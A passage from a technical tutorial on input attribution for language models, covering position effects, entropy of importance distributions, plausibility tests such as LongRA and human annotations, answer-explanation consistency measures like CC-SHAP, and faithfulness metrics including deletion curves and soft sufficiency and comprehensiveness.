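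| Score of "innovate" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the generated word | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

"Innovate" mattered for starting the idiom. Once the model had written "think outside", the rest was nearly certain whatever the prompt contained. Printing the probabilities under the plot makes this easy to recognise, so the analyst can explain the first word of the phrase instead of the last.

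Recent tokens can also be important because they carry information from the prompt, as intermediate results do in a calculation. Walker and Ewetz designed CAGE for that situation. An idiom and a calculation can look identical in a plot of direct scores, but tracing the influence back leads to the triggering word for the idiom and to the numbers in the question for the calculation.

### Importance at both ends of a long prompt

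In long prompts, importance is often concentrated at the beginning and the end. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, looked for such patterns across a 5,176-word chapter of *Harry Potter*. They asked whether the words that help a model predict the next word are also the ones that help predict a reader's brain activity. For each prediction, the model's input included up to 736 preceding words.

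The study used Integrated Gradients to score each word's importance and picked the smallest set of words that made up 60% of the total. It then counted how often words at each distance from the end of the context belonged to that set. For next-word prediction, the counts had a sharp peak at the end of the context and a smaller one at the beginning in nearly all of the seven models tested.

The height of the early peak shows how often a word at that distance was in the set, not how much importance it had. Few of the contexts were long enough to include words at the greatest distances, and the early words contributed far less importance overall than the recent ones.

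To summarise where the importance lies, Proietti and colleagues use a centre of mass, which is the average distance from the latest word, weighted by importance:

CoM = Σ dᵢaᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance of word i and aᵢ its score. The average alone is misleading when there are two peaks, so they add the weighted standard deviation of the distances. Three invented distributions over distances 0 to 100 show why both numbers are necessary:

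| Distribution | Centre of mass | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at distance 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Equal importance everywhere | 50 | 29 |
| Half at distance 0, half at distance 100 | 50 | 50 |

The two peaks may come from the model. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) tested language models on list recall while disrupting attention to one position at a time. Disrupting the first token worsened recall across the entire list, while disrupting any other position had only a local effect. A high score on the first token can therefore be faithful.

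The location of the question also matters. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) studied diffusion language models filling in a masked answer, given several examples. The gradients of the model LLaDA-MoE were larger for the first and last examples when the question was at the right-hand end, and for the text near the question when it was at the left-hand end. An analyst who suspects a position effect can move the question or shuffle the documents in the prompt to see whether the importance follows the content or stays in place.

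The attribution method can also create a peak. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels, so no position could be informative. For the classifier ModernBERT, the plain gradient still gave its top score to the first position far more often than chance in sequences of full stops and commas. Integrated Gradients scored positions more evenly but tended to score full stops higher than commas. Both methods were applied to the same classifiers, so the classifiers alone cannot account for the difference. These models process text in both directions and do not generate it, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text generators.

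Proietti and colleagues had the same problem. Mamba-1.4B had no clear early peak with Integrated Gradients, but it did with input times gradient and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Llama3.2-1B had a strange series of regular peaks that disappeared with SmoothGrad, with shorter contexts and on a second set of stories. A pattern that depends on the method is not a safe basis for claims about the model.

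### Flat distributions and entropy

Whether a distribution is flat or concentrated is hard to judge by eye, particularly when the colour scale differs between plots. Entropy puts a number on it. For scores p₁ to pₙ that are not negative and add up to one,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is in bits. It is 0 when one token has all the importance and log₂ n when n tokens share it equally. The effective number of tokens, 2^H, is the number of equally important tokens that would have the same entropy.

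For the scores (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the first token contributes 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.36 bits and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33 bits. The entropy is 1.36 bits, equivalent to 2^1.36 ≈ 2.6 equally scored tokens. Four equal scores would give 2 bits, or 4 tokens.

In the Dutch example, when the importance on the five English words is rescaled to sum to one, the effective number of words is 4.9 for "De", 3.9 for "zijn" and 3.7 for "baan". Even in the columns where the diagonal stands out, the importance is closer to being spread evenly over all five words than to being concentrated on one.

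Entropy doesn't depend on order, so importance at the start of a prompt counts the same as importance at the end. It also tends to rise with prompt length and with the number of pieces a word is split into. Dividing by log₂ n makes prompts of different lengths easier to compare.

A flat distribution can mean that the output depends on many tokens, as a summary does, or that it hardly depends on the prompt. If the analyst rescales the scores to sum to one, the two cases look the same, and checking the raw total is the quickest way to tell them apart. In another example from the 2024 paper on Inseq, a small model received Wikipedia passages along with a question, but the passages had little importance for its answer. Sarti and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the answer, and when they asked again without the passages, it still answered correctly.

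*DioR* (2025), a system that looks up documents when a model seems likely to hallucinate, treats a flat distribution as a sign of hallucination and a concentrated one as a sign that the answer is sound. This is too simple as a general rule, because a distribution can be concentrated on a sentence that the model misinterprets, and some harmless outputs have flat distributions, as the translation results below show.

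Wu and colleagues tried a more detailed version, which detects hallucinations from the average importance of each part of speech in the prompt. They expected a model to hallucinate when a command such as "tell me a story" had higher importance than the story's subject. Of the answers their detector flagged, 90% were hallucinations, but about 88% of all the test answers were hallucinations, so flagging answers at random would have done almost as well. The detector classified 70% of the answers correctly, while calling every answer a hallucination would have been right about 88% of the time.

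### Source share and entropy in translation

Entropy is more useful for comparing many distributions than for judging one. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) tracked entropy over the course of a translation. They also tracked the source share, the part of the importance that falls on the source sentence rather than on the translation so far.

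Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the model's top prediction and passes it back through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. The source and prefix shares therefore always add up to one. The researchers kept only positive contributions, because including negative ones did not give "reasonable contribution patterns" when they looked at the heat maps, so their results depend partly on a judgement of which heat maps looked plausible.

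The models translated from English into French. Each result is an average over 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source and target lengths, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens.

| Comparison | Source share | Entropy over source tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the translation | Lower | Rises for about two-thirds of the translation, then falls |
| Prefix written by the model, not by a human translator | Higher | Lower |
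| Random sentence as the prefix, compared with the right translation | Much lower | High at every position |
| More training data | Higher | Lower |

The source share in the first row is easy to misread because the prefix gets longer with every step. Even if all tokens were equally important, the share would fall from 100% for the first generated token to 20/42, or 48%, for the twenty-third. A falling share therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is starting to ignore the source.

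The other comparisons hold the position constant, so prefix length cannot explain the differences. The most informative comparison uses random prefixes. With these, the source share was much lower at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long. This suggests how a translation can drift from its source once the text written so far no longer matches it. Minimum risk training, which scores whole translations instead of single next words, made the model rely more on the source when given a random prefix.

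The entropy over the source was also very high for the final punctuation mark and the end marker. Determining that a sentence is complete requires information from all of it, so one would expect a flat distribution there. The model used the English end marker far more than any other source token. Voita and colleagues think it may help the model estimate how much of the sentence is left.

*An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) confirmed the main findings and used the same measurements to compare training methods. Models trained on real translations had focused source contributions, while those trained with back-translation, where a system produces one side of each sentence pair, spread importance more widely. The model trained on back-translation alone relied least on the source.

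Averages like these cover many prompts but only one output for each. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They compared the meaning of the answers with their attribution patterns, which covered the model's internal features at each position of the prompt. Answers were sometimes similar in meaning but very different in pattern, or the other way round. When a model samples its answers, an analyst should therefore plot several before treating one answer's pattern as typical for the prompt.

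## Judging whether a distribution is plausible

People usually judge an importance plot by checking whether the darkest words are the ones they would have picked. Researchers have tried to make this check more systematic, most simply by writing prompts in which it is obvious which words should matter.

### Prompts with a hint and a distractor

Vafa and colleagues built the LongRA (long-range agreement) dataset in 2021 from pairs of related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". Each prompt contains one word of the pair and leads up to the other, with an irrelevant sentence in brackets in between. In one prompt, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions a nightmare about their grandmother, and says they are staying in the capital. A plausible plot for the prediction "Tokyo" highlights "Japan" and "capital" but not the nightmare.

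Not every prompt can be used to test every model. Zhao and Shan kept only prompts for which a model made the same prediction with and without the distractor, which left 37 to 149 per model. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues kept the prompts their models completed correctly, 140 to 209 out of 573. The test therefore covers successes and provides little evidence about maps of a model's mistakes.

Zhao and Shan plot one example in full. The narrator arrives in Tennessee, checks into a hotel and falls asleep after a film. The distractor is about a phone call with her husband. The prompt ends with "I was staying in my favorite city," and GPT-2, in its version with 1.5 billion parameters, continues with "Nashville", the capital of Tennessee. The plot compares the methods that came first, second and last in the paper's faithfulness tests on LongRA:

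- ReAGent highlights "Tennessee" and "city" most clearly.
- Integrated Gradients also picks out "Tennessee" but gives importance to the phone call.
- Averaged attention picks out the two words less well than ReAGent.

In another example, the same model is given the start of a description of the game *Super Mario Land* and continues with "Nintendo". ReAGent assigns more importance to "Super Mario" than LIME does, which fits what most readers know about the game. ReAGent's map looks better, but ReAGent is not clearly the better method. For this model and dataset, LIME scored higher than ReAGent on one of the paper's two faithfulness measures (5.79 against 2.93) and lower on the other (1.48 against 2.38).

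### Counting hints and distractors

A single flattering example is easy to find, so Zhao and Shan also counted how often each method passed the test across the dataset. They used a smaller GPT-2 with 354 million parameters. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring tokens as the method's rationale, the part of the input that supposedly justifies the prediction. They calculated the share of rationales that included the hint and the share that contained no distractor tokens.

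A longer rationale is more likely to include both the hint and part of the distractor. Zhao and Shan choose the length with a greedy search for the smallest set of tokens from which the model still makes the same prediction. They acknowledge that this favours greedy search, which is one of the methods they compare.

| Method | Includes the hint | No distractor tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
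| Last-layer attention | 0.898 | 0.745 | 0.643 to 0.745 |
| Averaged attention | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.643 to 0.707 |
| ReAGent | 0.930 | 0.710 | 0.640 to 0.710 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.987 | 0.503 | 0.490 to 0.503 |
| Attention rollout | 0.357 | 0.930 | 0.287 to 0.357 |
| Input times gradient | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0 to 0.471 |

Gradient SHAP computes gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines. The last column follows from the other two and is not in the paper. If 93% of ReAGent's rationales include the hint and 71% avoid the distractor, then at least 64% and at most 71% do both.

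The two ratios are misleading when read separately. Attention rollout avoids the distractor most often, but it usually misses the hint too. Rollout favours early tokens, so a likely explanation is that many of its rationales come from the start of the prompt, before the distractor begins. A method that always picked the first three words would get a perfect score for avoiding the distractor.

The counts also give a different impression from the Nashville plot. The plot suggests a large gap between ReAGent and averaged attention, which is the weakest of the three methods there, but their ratios are almost identical. The models differ in size, which may account for some of this.

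Zhao and Shan do not report ratios for random tokens, but the Nashville prompt can be used for a rough estimate. It has 40 words, 14 of them in the distractor, so three words picked at random would include "Tennessee" 7.5% of the time and avoid the distractor 26% of the time. Most of the methods do much better, so the scores clearly contain some information about the hint.

### Why a pale distractor proves little

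Zhao and Shan say in a footnote that their study does not cover plausibility. They still use the Nashville and Nintendo examples to support the conclusion that ReAGent is more faithful than other methods when the context points to a specific answer. They also have perturbation-based scores for that claim, but the examples show only that ReAGent's maps match what a reader expects.

A distractor can affect the model's output without changing its top prediction. Suppose the model gives "Nashville" a probability of 0.85 without the distractor and 0.60 with it. "Nashville" is the top prediction both times, so the prompt stays in the dataset. But the distractor has changed the log-probability by log(0.60 / 0.85) = −0.35, and a map that gives it no importance misses this effect. The importance that Integrated Gradients gives to the phone call could be noise or could reflect an effect of this kind.

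A stricter dataset would keep only prompts in which the distractor hardly changes the probability. Even then, some words in the distractor might deserve nonzero scores, because a word that raises the probability can cancel out one that lowers it.

The position of the distractor also matters. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses a newer test with 2,000 paragraphs, each made up of a story passage as the distractor, a science passage and a question about the science. If the question is where photosynthesis mainly takes place, the importance for the answer "leaves" should fall on the relevant words of the science passage. The test subtracts the importance on the story from the importance on those words.

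The story always comes first and the evidence is always closer to the question, so a method that simply favours recent text will do well and one that favours early text will do badly. Consistent with this, attention rollout had the lowest score on all four models. Putting the story second in half of the paragraphs would separate the effect of position from the ability to find evidence. The paper also repeatedly describes the labels as human annotations, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 selected the relevant words.

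### Agreement with human annotations

Most prompts have no single obvious hint, so researchers ask people to mark the important words. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for 1,138 short Python tasks in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered essential for solving each task, and a third checked a sample. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.72 to 0.73 in the main rounds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On average, they marked 7 of the 29.6 words in a task. Nearly half of the marked words described properties, such as "first", "closer" or "all".

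Kou and colleagues compared these words with the top-scoring tokens from 12 attribution methods and six models. The table shows what share of the top five tokens the programmers had also marked. Random picks would match about 24% of the time.

| Model | Tasks solved | BERT masking | SHAP | Input times gradient | Last-layer attention | First-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 3.6% | 51.5% | 33.2% | 57.9% | 56.4% | 44.0% |
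| GPT-J | 11.6% | 49.9% | 33.3% | 42.7% | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| CodeGen | 23.7% | 51.8% | 33.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 32.7% | 34.7% | – | – | – |

BERT masking replaces each word with one that the language model BERT suggests, generates new code and measures how much the code's text changes. The last three methods need access to the model's internals, so they do not work for GPT-4.

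Kou and colleagues conclude that all six models attend to different words than programmers do. However, the measured agreement depends so much on the method that it is hard to treat as a property of the models. GPT-J agrees with the programmers on half of its top tokens under BERT masking, but on only 7.4%, far worse than chance, under first-layer attention.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out that an explanation may be implausible because the model reasons differently from people or because the explanation is unfaithful to the model. Measuring agreement with annotators cannot distinguish these causes, and a method could score highly on agreement just by favouring content words over prepositions.

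Closer agreement also does not mean better code. CodeParrot solved the fewest tasks of the six models but reached the highest agreement in the study. GPT-4 solved by far the most tasks, and its agreement was the lowest under BERT masking but narrowly the highest under SHAP. Random variation in GPT-4's newly generated code may have added noise to its BERT masking scores.

Agreement with human attention may still help in judging individual answers from one model. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation (2024)* cites a study in which a model wrote more accurate database queries when its attention was closer to that of programmers. The paper hypothesizes that poorly placed attention causes errors in code. The correlation alone does not establish this, because an easy task could produce both a correct answer and attention similar to programmers'. Kou and colleagues examined 211 incorrect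 programs and could explain only 27% of the errors with five attention patterns.

They also asked 22 computer science students to rate three kinds of highlighting for CodeGen: SHAP, input times gradient and last-layer attention, each with its top ten tokens highlighted. The students tended to favour SHAP, although it matched the programmers' labels least. The programmers had marked 33% of SHAP's top ten tokens, against 41% for input times gradient and 37% for attention. Which method seemed most plausible therefore depended on whether people marked the important words in advance or rated a finished plot.

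### Letting a judge model guess the output

Human labels take a lot of work to produce, and Kou and colleagues needed 192 hours for theirs. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, who developed the noise-based method Noiser, use a language model instead of people. Their answerability test checks whether another model can guess the output from the highest-scoring words alone.

Each prompt states a fact with the last word missing, such as one about the sport LeBron James plays. The test adds up the importance scores of the tokens in each word and keeps the top-scoring half of the words. The judge, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, receives only those words and must return the most likely completion. The answerability rate is the share of prompts for which its completion is correct. The answerability score also accounts for the share of total importance held by the selected words.

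| Method | Correct guess | Correct word among five guesses | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51% | 63% | 0.36 |
| Noiser | 45% | 60% | 0.44 |
| LIME | 39% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 31% | 49% | 0.23 |
| Last-layer attention | 31% | 43% | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20% | 41% | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 16% | 30% | 0.08 |

These are averages over six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the score column refers to the judge's first guess. Occlusion had a higher answerability rate than Noiser on five of the six models, although the paper's summary presents Noiser as consistently better than other methods on this measure. Occlusion also needed the fewest words when the researchers removed the least important words until the judge got the answer wrong.

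Noiser leads only on the answerability score, which can rise without a better choice of words. Suppose four words have importance scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the top two hold 70% of the importance. If the analyst squares the scores and rescales them to sum to one, the top two hold 83%. The judge receives the same words and makes the same guess, but the answerability score goes up. The rate is therefore more informative for comparing methods.

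A correct guess shows that the words were enough for the judge, which is much larger than the models under study and has already learned many of the facts. From "LeBron" and "sport" it can probably produce "basketball" whether or not the smaller model relied on those words. Conversely, if the small model wrote "basketball" mainly because "professionally" often precedes it in the training data, a faithful map would highlight "professionally" and the judge might guess wrong. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues therefore describe answerability as a measure of plausibility.

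The results would be easier to interpret with a baseline of randomly chosen halves. Half of a short prompt contains a lot of information, so some random halves would also be enough for the judge.

### Comparing an answer with the model's explanation of it

Another approach uses the model's own explanation for comparison. A chat model asked why it gave an answer will usually write a sensible explanation. The analyst can compute one importance distribution for the answer and another for the explanation, then compare them. If the answer depended on one part of the question and the explanation on another, the explanation may not describe how the model produced the answer.

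Parcalabescu and Frank turned this idea into a measure named CC-SHAP. It begins with a Shapley value φⱼ for each input token j and scales the values so that their sizes add up to one, while keeping their signs:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

For an output of several tokens, the method calculates these ratios for each output token and averages them. This gives one number per input token for the answer, aⱼ, and one for the explanation, eⱼ. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

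CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / ( √Σ aⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ² )

It is 1 when the two distributions are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, developed a successor that can handle far more examples. They replaced the Shapley values with LIME or a variant of Integrated Gradients, and explained the log-probability of the whole answer or explanation at once. Their preferred measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the tokens:

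1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / ( m(m² − 1) )

Here m is the number of input tokens and dⱼ is the difference between token j's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation.

This example uses invented scores to show how the two measures differ. The question is what kind of weather fills a boat's sails, and the model outputs "windy".

| | sails | boat | weather | kind | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
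| Answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | | |
| Explanation A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Explanation B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.13 | −1 |

Explanation A has the same order as the answer, so its rank correlation is perfect even though the scores differ in size. Explanation B reverses the order, but its cosine is still slightly positive because a cosine cannot fall below zero when no score is negative.

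### How well answers and explanations match

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five tasks with 100 examples each. On the three tasks they report in most detail, the average CC-SHAP ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, so the distributions for answers and explanations had little in common. Chat models usually scored higher than the base models they came from. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the score rose from −0.08 for the base Mistral 7B to 0.18 for its chat version, though the Falcon models showed no clear pattern. Model size made no consistent difference.

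Averages near zero may reflect estimation error rather than models making up their explanations. To save time, the researchers estimated the Shapley values from about twice as many random subsets as there were tokens, which is only 101 subsets for a 50-token prompt. Random errors in two lists of scores tend to move their similarity towards zero. The averages hardly changed when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the test, but an average over 100 examples can be stable even when the individual scores are noisy.

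The averaging step also gives "because" and "the" as much weight as the words that state the reason. Admoni and colleagues avoid this by using the log-probability of the whole text.

Their dataset contains more than 85,000 answers by two Llama models to multiple-choice questions, with about five explanations for each. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the average results were:

| Attribution method | Cosine | Spearman |
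|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients variant | 0.02 | 0.42 |

A model's explanations appear to match its answers more closely with LIME if the analyst uses the cosine, but with Integrated Gradients if the analyst uses the rank correlation. A single number for this match is therefore meaningless unless the report also names the attribution method and the measure.

The result also depends on which explanation is sampled. With LIME, the worst of the five explanations for each answer had an average rank correlation of 0.05, and the best had 0.32. In one example about sails, the answer and the best explanation both relied on "sails" and "windy", while the worst explanation shifted to "calm seas".

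But LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, though two random rankings of five explanations would average the same percentages. On these figures, knowing which explanation LIME ranks first doesn't help an analyst predict which one Integrated Gradients ranks first.

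The same problem limits what training can achieve. Admoni and colleagues trained the models to prefer their most consistent explanations over their least consistent ones. This raised the average rank correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.18 to 0.21 when they used LIME for both training and testing. When they trained with Integrated Gradients and tested with LIME, the correlation stayed at 0.18. They argue that the training did not just exploit quirks of one method, because the cosine also improved. However, both measures use the same attribution scores, so exploiting a quirk in those scores could improve both.

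Readers' plausibility ratings did not reflect any of this. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after it. Consistency scores for correct and incorrect answers also differed by about 0.01 at most, so a close match is no reason to trust the answer.

### What a mismatch shows

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that a faithful explanation must use the input in much the same way as the answer did, but that this similarity doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The second claim is safer than the first. Suppose a model's answer relies on the stereotype that nurses are women, but its explanation mentions only the nurse's role in the story. The answer and the explanation both depend heavily on the word "nurse", so their distributions match even though the explanation leaves out the stereotype.

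The first half is more debatable, because a good explanation may need words that the answer did not, for instance to say why another option is wrong. A model can choose "windy" because of "sails" and then mention calm seas to rule them out, so the explanation will depend on "calm" without being dishonest. A mismatch may also come from errors in either set of scores.

A mismatch is best treated as a reason to investigate further. If a word has high importance in the answer's distribution but doesn't appear in the explanation, the analyst can change that word and see whether the answer changes.

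Wang and Atanasova used a test of this kind to see whether importance scores can improve explanations. They inserted an adjective or adverb into a question. When this changed the model's answer, they counted the explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the inserted word. Across four models and three datasets, 54.81% of the original explanations failed. They then gave each model the five words with the highest attention-based scores for its answer and asked it to revise the explanation. After three rounds, the failure rate was 36.02%.

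Part of the improvement is almost automatic, because a model given a list of important words is likely to mention them, and the test only checks for the inserted word, not whether the explanation describes its effect correctly. But the list could help only if it contained the word that had changed the answer or led the model to mention it. The result is therefore modest evidence that the scores often pointed to a real cause. The look of a plot or the fluency of an explanation cannot provide such evidence.

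## Testing whether a plausible distribution is faithful

Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model's behaviour. The usual test is to remove the tokens that a method ranked highest and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, and recomputes the probability of the original answer after each removal. Plotting this probability against the number of removed tokens gives a deletion curve. If the ranking is faithful, the curve should drop early.

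Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.80, and a method ranks three prompt tokens in the order "France", "capital", "The". The table compares this order with a random one, using invented numbers.

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked order | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Random order | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The area under each curve is the average height of each step, averaged over all steps. For the ranked order this is (0.55 + 0.225 + 0.125) / 3 = 0.30, and for the random order it is (0.775 + 0.675 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.60. A smaller area is better. The curves start and end at the same height because both orders remove the same three tokens, so the difference in area comes only from the order of removal.

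An insertion test starts from an empty or neutral input and adds tokens, most important first. Sarpong and Commey trace it to work on images, where the test can start from a blurred picture. If the distribution is faithful, the curve should rise early, so a larger area under it is better.

An insertion curve is the deletion curve of the reversed ranking, read backwards. Suppose the random order in the table was "The", "capital", "France", which is the reverse of the ranking. After two removals only "France" was left, and the probability was 0.60. Inserting "France" first gives the same 0.60, adding "capital" gives 0.75, and adding "The" gives 0.80. Deleting the top tokens first tests whether the prediction depends on them, and inserting them first tests whether they are enough without the others.

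A ranking can perform differently on deletion and insertion tests. Nguyen compared each ranking with five random orders of 12 tokens and found that Integrated Gradients beat the random orders more often on deletion than on insertion. The unit can also be a sentence instead of a token. In Walker and Ewetz's sentence-level deletion tests, CAGE beat row attribution every time.

An area is hard to interpret on its own, because an answer that starts at 0.20 will usually have a smaller area than one that starts at 0.80, even if its ranking is poor. The analyst should therefore compare each ranking's area with the areas for several random orders of the same prompt and answer.

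A good ranking can still produce a flat curve. If "doctor" and "patient" carry the same information, the curve stays high until both are removed. The model may also be able to produce the answer without the prompt. When Rezaee and colleagues removed the evidence for sentences in Wikipedia-style biographies, the effect was limited, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. Scoring the answer with an empty prompt shows how far the curve could fall under any ranking.

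Areas under perturbation curves test only how the scores rank the tokens. To test the sizes of the scores as well, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random sets of tokens or sentences from the input. For each removal, they add up the importance scores of what is left and measure the probability that the model gives the original answer. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and probabilities.

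For example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 for "France", "capital" and "The" put all six token sets in the right order, so the correlation is 1. Scores of 3, 2 and 1.5 rank the three tokens the same way, but they add up to more for "capital" and "The" together (3.5) than for "France" alone (3). The answer's true probability is lower for the pair (0.30) than for "France" (0.60), so the correlation falls to 0.94.

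### Soft sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two other common measures use a fixed set of top-ranked tokens, the rationale. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, define them as follows, where p is the probability of the model's original prediction:

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full input) − p(input without the rationale))

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full input) − p(rationale alone))

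Higher is better for both. Researchers then rescale them by the effect of replacing the whole input with zeros. If the three tokens above were the whole input and "France" were the rationale, its normalised comprehensiveness would be (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.71.

These measures treat all tokens in the rationale alike. Two methods that both select "like" and "movie" get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the importance to "like" and the other to "movie". Zhao and Aletras therefore introduced soft versions, which damage every token in proportion to its score. They multiply each number in the embedding xᵢ by a random 0 or 1:

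x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q

For soft sufficiency, q is the token's importance score sᵢ, so important tokens keep most of their embedding. For soft comprehensiveness, q is 1 − sᵢ, so important tokens lose most of it. If an embedding has 1,000 numbers and the token's score is 0.4, soft sufficiency keeps about 400 of them and soft comprehensiveness removes about 400.

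Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard versions by counting how often each rated a real attribution method above random scores. They used BERT-type classifiers, five attribution methods and four datasets.

| Measure | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39.4% | 52.9% |
| Sufficiency | 34.9% | 46.2% |

The soft versions are better, but 52.9% is not a strong result for a test meant to recognise faithful scores. Ties count as failures, and some of the real methods may have been little better than random, so the figures may understate how well the measures work. The measures also disagree with each other. DeepLIFT, a gradient-like method, ranked first of the five under soft comprehensiveness but fourth under the hard version.

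### Why ReAGent's tests use the Hellinger distance

In text generators, the drop in one token's probability separates methods poorly, because damage to the input often brings that probability close to zero. Zhao and Shan therefore measure the Hellinger distance between the output distributions before and after the damage:

H(P, P′) = (1/√2) × √ Σ (√p_v − √p′_v)²

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens.

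Suppose the model originally gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2. One method's perturbation moves all the probability to "Lyon", and another's moves it all to "the". "Paris" falls from 0.8 to 0 both times, but the Hellinger distance is 0.74 in the first case and 1 in the second.

With H₀ for the distance between the original output and the output for an input of zeros, the measures become

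soft comprehensiveness = H(important tokens damaged) / H₀

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H(unimportant tokens damaged)) / H₀

The Hellinger distance doesn't show whether a token became more or less likely, so soft comprehensiveness also rises when damaging an input token makes "Paris" more likely. These measures are therefore better suited to scores that explain the whole next-token distribution than to scores that explain why the model chose "Paris".

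### ReAGent's results

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on three GPT and three OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Besides LongRA, they used TellMeWhy, which has questions about characters' motives in short stories, and WikiBio, where the model continues a biography. The table shows averages over the six models. Each value is the logarithm of the ratio between the method's result and the result for random importance scores, so zero means the method did no better than random.

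| Dataset | Measure | ReAGent | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongRA | Soft comprehensiveness | 5.402 | 1.865 (Integrated Gradients) |
| TellMeWhy | Soft comprehensiveness | 4.504 | 2.161 (averaged attention) |
| WikiBio | Soft comprehensiveness | 1.982 | 1.906 (LIME) |
| LongRA | Soft sufficiency | 1.136 | 0.451 (Integrated Gradients) |
| TellMeWhy | Soft sufficiency | 1.024 | 0.045 (Integrated Gradients) |
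| WikiBio | Soft sufficiency | 1.087 | 0.765 (Integrated Gradients) |

If these are natural logarithms, ReAGent's soft comprehensiveness on LongRA was about 220 times the random result, and Integrated Gradients' was about 6.5 times.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between model families. When each combination of model, dataset and measure is counted separately, ReAGent came first in 15 of 18 comparisons on the OPT models but only 8 of 18 on the GPT models. It was also sensitive to its settings. On the smallest GPT-2 model, its soft comprehensiveness on LongRA ranged from 1.481 to 4.009, while the runner-up scored 1.867.

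The random baseline may exaggerate the gaps. If scores add up to one, soft comprehensiveness erases about one token's worth of embedding values in total. A concentrated distribution takes most of them from one or two tokens. Random scores spread the loss across the prompt, so each token in a 36-token prompt loses about 3% of its embedding, which may barely change the model's output. A method could therefore beat random scores partly because its own scores are concentrated. Shuffling each method's scores among the tokens would be a fairer baseline.

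One result in the ReAGent paper fits this explanation. When Zhao and Shan replaced RoBERTa's suggestions with random vocabulary tokens, soft comprehensiveness rose on all six models, in one case from 2.269 to 5.578. Those runs took thousands of steps, and more steps can make ReAGent's scores more concentrated.

Doubling every importance score leaves the ranking unchanged but doubles the damage in the soft comprehensiveness test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore transforms the scores so that each method keeps the same expected amount of information.

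### Noiser's results on newer models

In 2025, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the same soft measures on Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They added the two log scores. Noiser ranked first on every model and dataset.

| Dataset | Noiser | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with the last word missing | 1.81 | 0.59 (input times gradient) |
| LongRA | 5.07 | 3.01 (occlusion) |
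| WikiBio | 5.58 | 3.67 (occlusion) |

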